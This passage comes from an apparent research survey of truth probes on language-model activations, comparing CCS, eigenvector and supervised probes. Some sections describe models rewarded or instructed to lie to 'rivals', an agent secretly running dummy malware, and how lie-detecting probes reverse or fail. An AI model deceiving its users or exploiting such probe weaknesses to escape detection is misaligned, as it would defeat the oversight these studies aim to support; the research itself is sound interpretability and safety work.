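The method can be used without knowing what the rival feature is. But it treats whatever is prominent in the pair averages as a distraction, and the right answer could be prominent there too. A model reads the whole film review before it reaches the label, so its representations of both texts may contain the sentiment $s$. If the clusters separated positive reviews from negative ones, $sl$ would be constant among the "positive" texts of each cluster, and normalisation would erase the signal the probe is meant to find.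 Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the averages contain no information about the right answer. They write that this seems to hold in practice but needs more study.

Each cluster also needs examples with different correct answers. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* describes the same weakness in ordinary CCS, which Burns and colleagues had tested only on balanced data. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues found in *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* that most unsupervised methods coped well with unbalanced sets of maths solutions, though they often got worse on unbalanced sets of computer commands. Clustering makes imbalance more likely because it divides the data into smaller groups. Laurito and colleagues allowed clusters as small as five pairs, and five reviews chosen at random from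 a balanced set have a 1 in 16 chance of all having the same sentiment.

Realistic rivals are harder to remove without weakening the truth signal, because they usually agree with the truth. Suppose Alice is right about 90% of reviews and the clusters follow her opinion. In the cluster that she calls positive, $sl$ averages 0.8 among the "positive" texts. Subtracting that average leaves only 36% of the signal's variance, before any rescaling, so the truth becomes much less prominent along with Alice's opinion. The planted features were random, so the experiments could not reveal this loss. Laurito and colleagues also say that their method doesn't distinguish a model's own knowledge from knowledge that it simulates.

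### CCS as an eigenproblem

Schouten and Bloem changed the training criterion instead of the data. One version of the relative measure of consistency that they propose compares the variance of the sums $a+b$ with the variance of the activations themselves:

$$E[(a+b)^2] - \big(E[a^2] + E[b^2]\big) = 2E[ab].$$

This number is strongly negative when the two texts of each pair lie far apart on opposite sides of zero. Minimising it is the same as maximising $-2E[ab]$, the last term in Emmons's formula. In the earlier table of directions, C ranks first under principal components, with a variance of 9, while A ranks first under the new criterion.

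There is a standard way to find the best direction. Let the rows of the matrices $X_+$ and $X_-$ be the normalised activations of the "Yes" texts and the "No" texts. The directions to consider are the solutions $v$ of

$$-\big(X_+^{\top}X_- + X_-^{\top}X_+\big)\,v = \lambda v.$$

Such a $v$ is called an eigenvector, and $\lambda$ is its eigenvalue. A larger eigenvalue means a stronger contrast between the two texts. A computer can solve the equation directly, without a random starting point, and the solution is a ranked list of perpendicular directions instead of a single probe.

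Schouten and Bloem compared the methods on Llama 2 7B. With the activation of the answer word, the accuracies of CCS, the top principal component and the top eigenvector were within one percentage point of one another on the five datasets where CCS was reliable. The next table shows the accuracy, in percent, with the activation of the full stop after the answer. The CCS figures are medians over 30 starting points.

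| Dataset | CCS | Top principal component | Top eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 92 | 56 | 93 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Cities | 98 | 51 | 99 |
| Amazon reviews | 93 | 53 | 93 |
| Film reviews | 88 | 87 | 89 |

On three of the datasets, the top principal component had close to chance accuracy. Truth was the second component for cities and Amazon reviews and the fourth for comparisons. This qualifies Emmons's conclusion. Contrast pairs are enough when they make truth the feature that varies most, but when another feature varies more, the result also depends on how the method weighs consistency against variance.

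The eigenvalues also help explain why CCS is unstable on some datasets. For Amazon reviews, the first eigenvalue is clearly larger than the rest, so one direction stands out. For SNLI, several eigenvalues are of similar size, and CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%, while the top eigenvector gave 82% every time. Across their datasets, Schouten and Bloem found the same link between unreliable probes and eigenvalues of similar size.

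COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, shows that the top-ranked eigenvector can track something other than the correct answer. Each question gives an event and asks which of two sentences is the more likely cause or effect. For "The scientist conducted an experiment", the choices are that she validated her theory and that she fabricated her data. The top eigenvector was only 53% accurate. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that the eigenvector separated unpleasant events from pleasant ones. This feature was in the data without being planted, because the two choices often differ in tone as well as in plausibility.

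The second eigenvector was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best of the 30 CCS probes, so it probably carries the right answer. But Schouten and Bloem needed the labels to find that out, because an eigenvalue measures only how strongly a feature contrasts within pairs, and a character's opinion can contrast as strongly as the truth.

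## Supervised probes trained where two readings coincide

Random words like "Banana" are a weak test for supervised probes, because a feature that agrees with the labels only half the time doesn't help a probe predict them. A harder test needs a rival feature that always agrees with the truth in the training data and always disagrees with it in the test data. A probe that tracks the truth should then have an AUROC near 1 on the test data, and a probe that tracks the rival should be near 0.

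### A secret for allies only

Dylan Jayabahu built a test of this kind for *The Truth Was Never Gone*. The model's instructions contain a secret bit, such as "The access flag is currently set to 1". A user then claims to be either an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The rules of the game require the model to give an ally the true value and a rival the opposite one.

| Label | Ally, bit is 1 | Ally, bit is 0 | Rival, bit is 1 | Rival, bit is 0 |
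|---|---|---|---|---|
| True bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Prescribed answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The labels for the truth and the prescribed answer are identical on ally trials and opposite on rival trials, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be tracking either one. The model answers in a code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, that changes from trial to trial, so a probe cannot succeed by linking one letter to one value.

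Some models learned the game through reinforcement learning, which rewarded truthful answers to allies and false answers to rivals. Others were simply instructed to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained logistic regression probes on the activation of the last token before the answer.

### Why the two AUROCs add up to 1

Take a probe trained on ally trials. Let $s_1$ be its score on a random rival trial where the true bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one where the true bit is 0. Counting ties as half, its AUROC as a truth probe is

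$$A_{\text{truth}} = \Pr[s_1 > s_0] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s_1 = s_0].$$

For the prescribed answer, the positive and negative cases swap places:

$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = \Pr[s_0 > s_1] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[s_0 = s_1].$$

One of the two scores must be higher unless they are equal, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. Suppose the probe scores two rival trials where the bit is 1 at 0.2 and 0.6, and two where it is 0 at 0.5 and 0.9. The trial where the bit is 1 scores higher in only one of the four comparisons (0.6 against 0.5). The AUROC is therefore 0.25 for the truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

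### Reversed, but not erased

The table gives AUROCs for the true bit on rival trials, using activations from each model's last layer.

| Model | False answers to rivals | Probe trained on ally trials | Probe trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
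| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, fixed answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded, fixed answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

The probe with an AUROC of 0.006 ranks almost every pair of rival trials in the wrong order, which it could not do without information related to the true bit. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.994. The probe trained on both kinds of trial confirms that the bit is still decodable, so the 0.006 does not show that Gemma learned to hide or erase the truth.

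Other researchers have reported AUROCs below 0.5 on deceptive models. Jayabahu cites 0.376 from Taufeeque and colleagues and 0.374 from Natarajan and colleagues, but doesn't claim that the same ambiguity explains them.

The probe trained on both kinds of trial also has to classify ally trials correctly, so it is not just the ally probe with its sign reversed. In four of the rewarded models, the two probes' directions had a cosine similarity between 0.53 and 0.59 at the last layer, whereas an exact reversal would give −1.

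The last two models in the table never learned the full game. They gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, so about half of those answers were false by coincidence. Their ally probes still ranked most rival trials correctly, although the training labels were just as ambiguous as for the other models. The layer also mattered in the rewarded Gemma models, where the ally probe worked well on rival trials at layer 16 of 42 and reversed only at later layers.

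Even a reversed probe could be tracking the model's upcoming output rather than the prescribed answer, because the two are the same in a model that always follows the rules.

A probe can use other features even when the truth alone gives perfect accuracy. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved this for max-margin probes, which place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples. Such a probe also uses a correlated feature if that feature separates the examples nearest to the boundary. Logistic regression tends towards the max-margin solution under mild conditions.

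Suppose the true bit puts an activation at 1 or −1 on one axis, and the prescribed answer puts it at 1 or −1 on another. Ally trials then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). A boundary based only on truth is at a distance of 1 from each, while one that uses both features equally is at a distance of √2, so the max-margin probe uses both. Rival trials lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so the probe gives them all a score of 0. If the prescribed answer had a larger effect on the activations than the true bit, the probe would rank rival trials in the opposite order to the truth, as happened with negated sentences when the polarity direction was longer.

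### Refitted and frozen probes

Researchers often compare how well a probe works under different prompts. They can train a new probe for each prompt, or train one and use it unchanged on all of them. Jayabahu tried both on Llama-3.1-8B, using 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals, plus a simpler version of the game without the letter code. The model's weights were the same throughout.

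Probes refitted to the ally trials for each wording had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, trained on ally trials with one wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the other 14 wordings. The gap was largest for a wording where the refitted probe scored 0.080 on rival trials and the frozen one scored 0.986, although both labelled every held-out ally trial correctly.

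The frozen probe shows that much of the variation in the refitted probes' AUROCs across wordings came from the probes themselves. Two wordings that produced almost the same rate of deception, 80.3% and 80.5%, gave refitted AUROCs of 0.998 and 0.080. Someone who looked only at the refitted probes might think that certain wordings made the model conceal the truth.

Freezing a probe can also mislead. Jayabahu applied a frozen probe, trained on both allies and rivals, to a version of the game in which the model has to work out the bit. On the rewarded Gemma model, its AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while a refitted probe reached 1.000. A frozen probe tests whether one direction carries over to a new condition, so it can fail even when a refitted probe shows that the information is decodable there.

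### What the game leaves open

In the main experiments, the secret bit appears in the prompt, so a successful probe may only be reading a copy of it. One version addresses this by making the model work out the bit, for example from the lengths of two queues and a rule that the bit is 1 if the first is shorter. On the instructed Gemma model, probes trained on both kinds of trial stayed near chance up to layer 16, then reached 1.000 in later layers. A stated bit was readable by layer 4. The delay suggests the probe wasn't just reading a copied token.

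However, this version did not reproduce the extreme reversal. Three attempts to teach it with reinforcement learning failed. One instructed Gemma run deceived rivals on 54.5% of trials, and its ally probe's score fell only to 0.374.

The probes trained on both kinds of trial had about 700 examples, compared with about 350 for the ally probes. Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers, so some of the improvement could come from the extra data. Training on both kinds of trial also requires correctly labeled examples of deception, which a developer is unlikely to have before catching a model deceiving.

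Jayabahu also tested whether steering, which here means adding the probes' directions to the model's activations, affects behaviour. In a rewarded Gemma model that always deceived rivals, steering with the direction trained on both kinds of trial made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times as long as a typical activation.

On the instructed Gemma model, steering at layer 32 had more effect on rival trials where the true bit was 1. Depending on the strength and sign of the steering, the share of truthful answers ranged from 37% to 52% with the direction trained on both kinds of trial, and from 16% to 93% with the ally direction. The direction trained on both kinds of trial therefore had less effect on behaviour, even though it read out the truth more accurately.

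Steering along the ally direction applies the same push to every trial, so it may simply make the model more likely to answer "1", which is truthful whenever the bit is 1. The larger effect therefore doesn't show that the direction represents truth. After Jayabahu removed from the activations the direction trained on both kinds of trial, a new probe could still recover the bit perfectly, so the weak effect of steering doesn't show that the model ignores the bit, either.

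### Correctness or the model's own judgement

A similar ambiguity affects probes that predict whether a model's answer is correct. Models usually endorse their correct answers and are less likely to endorse their wrong ones, so such a probe might track whether the model endorses its answer instead of whether the answer is correct. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) tested this on four models, using maths problems and questions about which actor played a film character.

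For each question, Lu sampled eight answers and kept one correct and one wrong answer if the model had produced both. Lu then asked the model whether it believed each answer was correct, and kept a pair only if the model gave either "Yes" or "No" a probability of at least 70% for both answers. The probes read the last token of the answer, before the model saw the question about its belief.

Lu trained difference-of-means probes on one kind of question, using only correctness labels, and tested them on the other kind. The test included only correct answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. The table shows how often the probe scored a wrong answer above a correct one.

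| Model | Trained on maths, tested on films | Trained on films, tested on maths |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.722 | 0.653 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.567 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.721 | 0.788 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.874 | 0.686 |

All eight numbers are above 0.5, so the probes matched the model's judgement more often than they matched the facts. Correctness and judgement are opposite labels on these answers, so the AUROC for correctness is 1 minus each number, which gives 0.126 for OLMo's film questions.

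Unlike in the game with allies and rivals, the two labels did not coincide completely in training. They disagreed on between 25% and 45% of the answers. A simplified version of Lu's model of the activations shows how the judgement can still win. Suppose an activation contains a vector $a$ if the answer is correct and $-a$ if it is wrong, plus $b$ if the model endorses the answer and $-b$ if it rejects it. Let $d$ be the share of correct answers that the model endorses minus the share of wrong answers that it endorses. The difference-of-means direction is then $2a + 2db$. If $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular, a wrong, endorsed answer scores higher than a correct, rejected one by

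$$(2a + 2db)\cdot(2b - 2a) = 4\big(d\,|b|^2 - |a|^2\big).$$

On the maths problems, Qwen2.5-14B endorsed 45% of its correct answers and 11% of its wrong ones, so $d$ is about 0.34. The probe would therefore follow the model's judgement on similar problems if $b$ were more than about 1.7 times as long as $a$.

Lu tried to cancel out the model's judgement by comparing correct and wrong answers separately among those the model endorsed and those it rejected, then averaging the two differences. The resulting direction still had an AUROC for correctness between 0.167 and 0.441 on the other kind of question. A direction built the same way for the model's judgement scored between 0.572 and 0.928. When Lu analysed all the answers together, the correctness direction responded to correctness, but two to four times as strongly to judgement.

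Cases of disagreement were enough to recover the truth in the game with allies and rivals, but not here. One likely reason is that the game gives the model the true bit, whereas when a model confidently endorses a wrong answer, it may contain little internal sign of the mistake. The results also come from selected questions, so they don't show how often a probe would face such conflicts in ordinary use.

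Whether these probes failed depends on their purpose. They would mislead someone trying to catch a model's confident mistakes, but might suit someone trying to learn what the model takes to be correct. Even then, the model's "Yes" is only another output, and Lu notes that it may reflect how familiar or fluent an answer is, or a commitment to an answer already given.

A correctness probe might also detect only how hard a question is for models in general. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from a question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes that read a different model's activations often did about as well as those that read the model's own. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, so one model's success largely predicted another's.

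Ashuach and colleagues then tested the same probes only on questions where one model was right and the other wrong. A model's own activations now gave an advantage of about 5% on factual questions and none on maths problems.

### How much overlap can a probe tolerate?

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known labels for voice, tense, sentiment and topic, then varied how often positive sentiment and science appeared together in the probes' training data. The two were unrelated in the test sentences. Linear probes on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B worked about equally well up to a training correlation of 0.5 and got worse beyond that. With past tense and passive voice, performance dropped sharply once the correlation reached 0.9.

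If two yes-or-no properties are each true half the time and have a correlation of 0.9, they agree in 95% of cases. Mueller and colleagues note that, in theory, even a couple of examples where the properties differ can be enough to separate them.

But a low correlation doesn't make a probe reliable. The counts in Lu's training data imply correlations of only about 0.1 to 0.5 between correctness and judgement, a range in which the probes for sentiment and subject worked well. Sentiment and subject are easy to read from a sentence's wording, while the correctness of an answer may be represented much more weakly in the activations. How much correlation a probe can tolerate therefore depends on how prominent each property is.

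Mueller and colleagues also studied features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation as a longer list of feature values, most of them zero. Most features predicted only one of the four properties, but steering with the best feature for one property often changed others too, as measured by probes on the model's last layer.

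## Both kinds of probe tested on the same data

The experiments with planted words and opinions mostly tested unsupervised probes, and the game with allies and rivals tested only supervised ones. The models, prompts and rival features differed too, so we can't tell from those results which kind of probe is more reliable. Two larger comparisons ran both kinds on the same questions and models.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

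Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly if the name "Alice" appears in the prompt and to make a predictable mistake if the name is "Bob". Bob accepts a sum only if the first digit of the result is one too high, so he calls "45 + 27 = 82" true and "45 + 27 = 72" false. He calls a product review positive if it contains any word from a list of 2,000 positive words. They trained each of eight base models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions.

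Mallen and colleagues then trained probes on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. As in the game with allies and rivals, the correct answer and the model's output are the same in the training prompts but often differ in the test prompts.

The hardest test used only the easiest quarter of Alice's questions for training and the hardest quarter of Bob's for testing. It imitates the situation of a developer who can label simple questions but wants to use the probe on difficult ones, where the model's output may be wrong. For example, a sum counts as harder if the smaller of its two numbers is larger, and a question about a city if the city has fewer people.

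To score a probe, Mallen and colleagues compared its AUROC for the correct answer, $A$, with those of two reference probes on the model's last layer. The floor is a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, which averaged 0.53 on hard questions. The ceiling is a probe trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts, which averaged 0.87. The score is the share of this gap that the probe recovers:

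$$\frac{A - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

An AUROC of 0.70 on hard questions would therefore give (0.70 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53), or 50%. The table shows the average share in percent.

| Method | Trained on Alice, tested on Bob | Trained on Alice's easy questions, tested on Bob's hard ones | Trained on all questions, tested on Bob's hard ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 81 | 68 | |
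| Difference of means | 76 | 69 | |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 89 | 75 | |
| Difference of means on contrast pairs | 85 | 72 | |
| CCS | 66 | 54 | 15 |
| Top principal component | 66 | 54 | 36 |

Every method recovered more than half of the gap after training on Alice's easy questions. The fairest comparison is among the four methods that use contrast pairs. With these methods, labels raised the share recovered from 54% to 72% or 75%.

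The most surprising result, in the last column, is that both unsupervised methods did much worse when trained on all the questions, even though Mallen and colleagues used the correct answers to decide which of a probe's two groups meant "true". Being able to train on any question, including Bob's hard ones, is supposed to be the main advantage of unsupervised probes. Mallen and colleagues conclude that these methods don't benefit directly from being unsupervised. The probes probably did worse because Bob's prompts introduce a second consistent set of answers, which a probe can find instead of the correct ones, though harder questions may also produce a weaker truth signal.

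### Which layers worked

The supervised probes' results depended heavily on which layer they used. Early layers carried little information of any kind. Probes on the middle layers usually gave the correct answer for Bob's prompts, while those on later layers sometimes matched the model's output instead, as some ally probes did in *The Truth Was Never Gone*.

Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer where a probe's advantage over guessing was at least 95% of the best layer's, measured on the kind of question the probe trained on. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.50, so if the best layer had an AUROC of 0.90, they would take the first layer to reach 0.88. A developer could apply this rule without any examples of the model answering wrongly. But Mallen and colleagues proposed it because middle layers had transferred best in the models they tested, so it may not suit other models.

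The unsupervised probes, CCS and the top principal component, were less accurate than the supervised ones and rarely matched the model's output at any layer. But their accuracy on Alice's easy questions was a good predictor of their accuracy on Bob's hard ones, whereas a supervised probe could do very well on the easy questions and then either transfer to the hard ones or reverse on them.

The correct answer was still in the activations when the model answered as Bob. A probe trained on correct answers in Bob's prompts recovered 98% of the gap. Probes trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts did not simply switch to matching the model's output when tested on Alice's prompts. The models seem to represent both sets of answers whichever name is in the prompt, and the labels determine which set a supervised probe finds.

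### Varying the wording of the prompts

In most of these experiments, every question in a set had the same wording. Mallen and colleagues also trained versions of Mistral 7B on prompts that varied in style and syntax. On Bob's hard questions, CCS fell from 67% of the gap to −1%, slightly below the floor, and the top principal component fell from 59% to 6%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Varied wording adds other prominent features that an unsupervised method can find, whereas training on labels leads a supervised probe to ignore them.

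Ending every prompt with the question "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52% and the top principal component to 64%. Instructions had a similar effect on TruthfulQA and CommonClaim, where changing the prompt helped the unsupervised probes most.

A developer could also use probes to detect that something has changed, without relying on them for the right answer. Mallen and colleagues collected the outputs of the probes at all layers on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far each new set of outputs lay from the usual pattern. This distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.94 for supervised probes. The method did noticeably worse on the few datasets where the model had hardly learned Bob's mistakes, which suggests that it detects more than Bob's name.

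These models are easier to study than most. A name in the prompt marks every case where the model may answer wrongly, and Mallen and colleagues taught each model only two sets of answers. They think it's implausible that an ordinary model represents every character's opinions in every prompt.

### Convenient data and harder data

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues found in *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* that simple methods can get good results without labels when the data is convenient. Their datasets had roughly equal numbers of true and false answers, no feature more prominent than truth, and a clear answer to every question. On two of them, simple unsupervised methods nearly matched training on fewer than 3,000 correct labels, and in a separate test CCS often came close to a supervised probe. But with over ten times as many examples, fine-tuning on correct labels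 improved by about 10 percentage points, while the unsupervised methods mostly didn't improve.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues from the same group then removed the convenient conditions one at a time. They gave each method a Llama 3.1 model, unlabelled examples of the target task, and a labelled set of much easier statements. CCS and the top principal component used the unlabelled examples. A supervised probe, called the easy-to-hard probe here, used only the easy statements. The comparison also included prompting methods such as bootstrapping, which repeatedly gives the model its own earlier answers as solved examples.

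The easy statements were Marks and Tegmark's number comparisons. This choice is questionable because Garg's classifiers could label such comparisons almost perfectly from the wording alone. But adding other simple datasets made little difference in preliminary tests.

### Features more prominent than truth

In the first challenge, each method used Llama 3.1 8B to choose the correct solution to a school maths problem from a pair. Canavan and colleagues then added a distracting feature to one solution in each pair, chosen at random. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor gave the same answer. In another, the solution had extra punctuation, and in a third, it was written in the past or future tense.

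For most methods, the professor's agreement lowered accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while punctuation changed it by less than 5 points and tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that agreement is the most prominent of these features in the model's activations. Farquhar and colleagues' experiments fit this explanation, but the main evidence for it here is the drop in accuracy itself.

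Two further datasets contain competing features that nobody added. LIAR consists of political statements labeled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. With a prompt about whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness, as they should. With a prompt about whether the statement was factually correct, the answers still matched leaning better for every method except ensembles of principal components, which combine many directions.

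The easy-to-hard probe made the same mistake, even though its training labels had nothing to do with politics. Training on labels from one task did not stop it from picking up a prominent feature of another. But Llama 3.1 8B may also contain much less information about whether a politician's remark is accurate than about which side it favours, which would leave little truth signal for any probe to find.

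The other dataset contained comments from a news site, and its competing features were toxicity and sexual explicitness. When the question was about sexual explicitness, the answers from every method except bootstrapping matched toxicity about as well as they matched sexual explicitness, or better.

### Training data with few positive cases

Someone looking for rare misbehaviour will have mostly harmless examples. Unbalanced data should be a problem for CCS because of its normalisation. Suppose a share $q$ of the claims in the training data are true, and let the truth signal be 1 for a true text and −1 for a false one. Among the "Yes" texts, this signal averages $2q - 1$, and subtracting the average leaves a variance of

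$$1 - (2q-1)^2 = 4q(1-q).$$

This is 1 if half of the claims are true, about 0.04 if 99% are, and 0 if all are. When all the claims are true, every "Yes" text is true and every "No" text is false, so normalisation removes the difference between true and false texts along with the difference between the final words.

The results on maths problems only partly confirmed this. CCS and the top principal component did much worse than on balanced data when all the solutions in the training data were correct, as expected, but they did as well or better when all the solutions were wrong. This may be because the model represents some wrong solutions as more clearly wrong than others. Normalisation removes the average but not these differences, which a probe might still use.

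The second test was closer to a real application. Each example was a sequence of ten computer commands from an AI agent that was either doing an ordinary task or secretly downloading and running dummy malware. Unsupervised probes were weak even with equal numbers of safe and malicious sequences. Canavan and colleagues attribute this partly to prominent features such as length. Safe and malicious sequences had similar lengths, so a probe that sorted them by length would have done little better than guessing.

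When 99% or 100% of the training data was safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, reaching 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B. The balance of the target data could not affect this probe, because it trained only on comparisons of numbers. On Llama 3.1 8B, though, the same kind of probe reached only 0.67, less than the 0.75 that CCS achieved on that model with balanced data.

The dataset also has an accidental clue. A weaker model wrote at least one command in 58% of the safe sequences but in none of the malicious ones. A classifier that detected only these commands would have an AUROC of 0.58 + 0.42/2, or 0.79. The clue alone can't explain the score of 0.87, but it might have contributed.

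### Questions without a right answer

A good method should also give intermediate scores when there is no definite answer. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3.1 70B with a mix of maths solutions and political value judgements, such as the claim that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental. Ideally, correct solutions would score very high, wrong ones very low and political claims in between.

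They measured this with a quantity called relative confidence. Let $G$ be the scores for maths and $P$ those for politics, with averages $\mu_G$ and $\mu_P$. Relative confidence is the share of the total variance that comes from within the maths scores:

$$\frac{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G)}{\tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(G) + \tfrac12\mathrm{Var}(P) + \tfrac14(\mu_G - \mu_P)^2}.$$

The table works this out for three simple cases, in which half of the scores in a group take each value shown.

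| What the probe does | Maths scores | Political scores | Relative confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is unsure only about politics | 1 and −1 | 0 | 100% |
| Is equally confident about both | 1 and −1 | 1 and −1 | 50% |
| Separates maths from politics | 1.5 and 0.5 | −0.5 and −1.5 | 10% |

Every unsupervised and easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some with an AUROC above 0.8 on the maths. CCS failed by learning to tell the two subjects apart. Bootstrapping did well on the maths but ended up treating all the liberal claims as correct.

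The CCS failure is partly due to the unusual mixture, since real data would rarely combine two such different subjects. But we should expect CCS to be overconfident, because its loss rewards extreme outputs for every question. A supervised probe can do better if its builder labels the political claims 0.5, as Canavan and colleagues did for comparison, but the builder then has to know in advance which questions have no answer.

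### Combining labels and consistency

An unsupervised method might still be useful if truth is a prominent feature but not the most prominent one. Schouten and Bloem found such a case in COPA, where the pleasantness of an event was more prominent than the correct answer. On SNLI, the first and third principal components each classified 77% of the examples correctly, which suggests that more than one direction held relevant information. A probe that combined several directions, or used a few labels to choose among them, might do better.

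Canavan and colleagues tried both ideas. Their simplest hybrid adds the CCS loss on the target questions to an ordinary supervised loss on the easy statements. Their ensembles add up the scores of 128 or 256 directions, which are either random or the top principal components. There are two ways to set the weights:

- **By consensus.** Directions join the ensemble one at a time. Each gets a weight of 1 if it agrees with the ensemble so far on more than half of the training examples, and −1 otherwise.
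- **By easy labels.** Each direction gets a weight proportional to $e^{10(A - 0.5)}$, where $A$ is its AUROC on the easy statements. A direction with an AUROC of 0.9 thus counts about 20 times as much as one with 0.6.

Consensus determines only the sign of each direction, so it can't favour truth over another property that many of the directions share. Easy labels can, but only if the directions that work on number comparisons also work on the target task.

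Neither idea was reliable. Ensembles of principal components avoided the political trap in LIAR but not the similar one in the news comments. In the test with political value judgements, an ensemble of principal components weighted by easy labels was less accurate on the maths than some other methods. On the unbalanced command data, none of the combined methods came close to the easy-to-hard probe's 0.87 on the larger model. Canavan and colleagues also scaled the directions to have equal influence, but this made the ensembles worse on maths problems with the professor's opinion.

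They tested Laurito and colleagues' cluster normalisation on the same problems. It brought no appreciable improvement, although it had helped CCS considerably when Alice stated her opinion. The prompts may explain the difference. Alice always says "positive" or "negative", which makes two clear clusters likely, but the professor gives a different number for each problem.

An earlier hybrid from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, uses the method based on principal components but adds the condition that a probe should give similar scores to sentences that mean the same thing. The builder can also include labels. The added condition could rule out features of style, which change when someone rewords a sentence, but not a character's opinion, which stays the same.

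### How the two kinds fail

The table compares supervised and unsupervised probes across these experiments and the earlier ones.

| | Supervised probes | Unsupervised probes |
|---|---|---|
| What constrains the probe | Agreement with people's labels | Opposite, confident scores for the two texts in a contrast pair, or large differences between them |
| Sentences it can train on | Those that people can label correctly | Any that can form contrast pairs, though unbalanced data can do harm |
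| Rival feature it tends to find | One that agrees with the labels, including their mistakes | The most prominent one that differs within the pairs |
| How failure shows | Low or reversed accuracy where truth and the rival differ | Results that change with the starting point or prompt, but sometimes no visible sign |
| What it needs from outside | Correct labels, and test cases that separate truth from its rivals | A way to tell the true group from the false one, and a reason to expect truth to be prominent |
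| If the model knows more than the labellers | It has to transfer from easy questions, and may give the labellers' answer instead | It can train on the hard questions, but people can't check which feature it found |

The last row matters most for people who want to use probes on questions that nobody can answer. How well a supervised probe transfers to harder questions seems to depend on what makes them hard. Mallen and colleagues' probes lost only a little accuracy on hard questions that had the same form as the easy ones. Poulis and colleagues made questions harder by adding steps, and their probes transferred much worse. Unsupervised probes avoid this transfer, but Canavan and colleagues warn that they can fail without anyone noticing, because people would use them where they have no labels to test them with.

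Both kinds of probe fail when another feature is prominent and agrees with truth on every question people can check. Mallen and colleagues describe a model that relies entirely on something that differs from truth only on questions people can't check. Suppose the model always gives the answer its trainers would accept, like Christiano and colleagues' human simulator. The feature representing that answer would match the labels, take opposite values for a statement and its negation, and probably be prominent because it determines the output. A supervised probe and an unsupervised one could then agree on nearly every question and both be wrong on the ones people can't check.

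## What would make a decoded signal a belief

A probe that got every answer right, even on questions that people can't check, would be a good guide to the truth, but it might still not show what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann give the example of someone who forecasts stock prices using tips from an uncle. The uncle is systematically wrong, so the forecaster does very well by reversing every tip. The forecasts rest entirely on the uncle's advice, but they aren't his beliefs, since the uncle still buys the stocks he expects to rise.

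A probe could be like the forecaster, because it is trained to produce accurate outputs, and any information in the activations may help it do so, whether or not the model treats that information as true.

### Probe scores and degrees of belief

Even a probe that finds the right signal may mismeasure how strongly the model believes something. A CCS probe can't measure degrees of belief, because its loss always rewards more extreme outputs, regardless of how confident the model is.

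Economists elicit a person's degree of belief by offering payments that the person can expect to be highest if they report it honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein give the Brier score as an example. A person who announces a probability $x$ receives $1 - (1-x)^2$ dollars if the statement is true and $1 - x^2$ dollars if it is false. Someone who is 60% confident can expect 76 cents for announcing 0.6, but only about 61 cents for announcing 0.99.

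Supervised probes usually train on a loss with the same property, but it applies to the probe and not to the language model. Suppose the activations show a certain pattern whenever the model is 60% confident, and 90% of the labelled statements with that pattern are true. The best output for the probe is then 0.9, which reflects how often those statements are true rather than how confident the model is.

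Levinstein and Herrmann suggest training probes on chances instead of truth values. A prompt could describe an urn with six yellow balls and four purple ones, and the label for "The ball drawn is purple" would be 0.4. This would give the probe intermediate cases to learn from, but it might learn to read the chance implied by the prompt and still reveal little about the model's confidence in ordinary facts.

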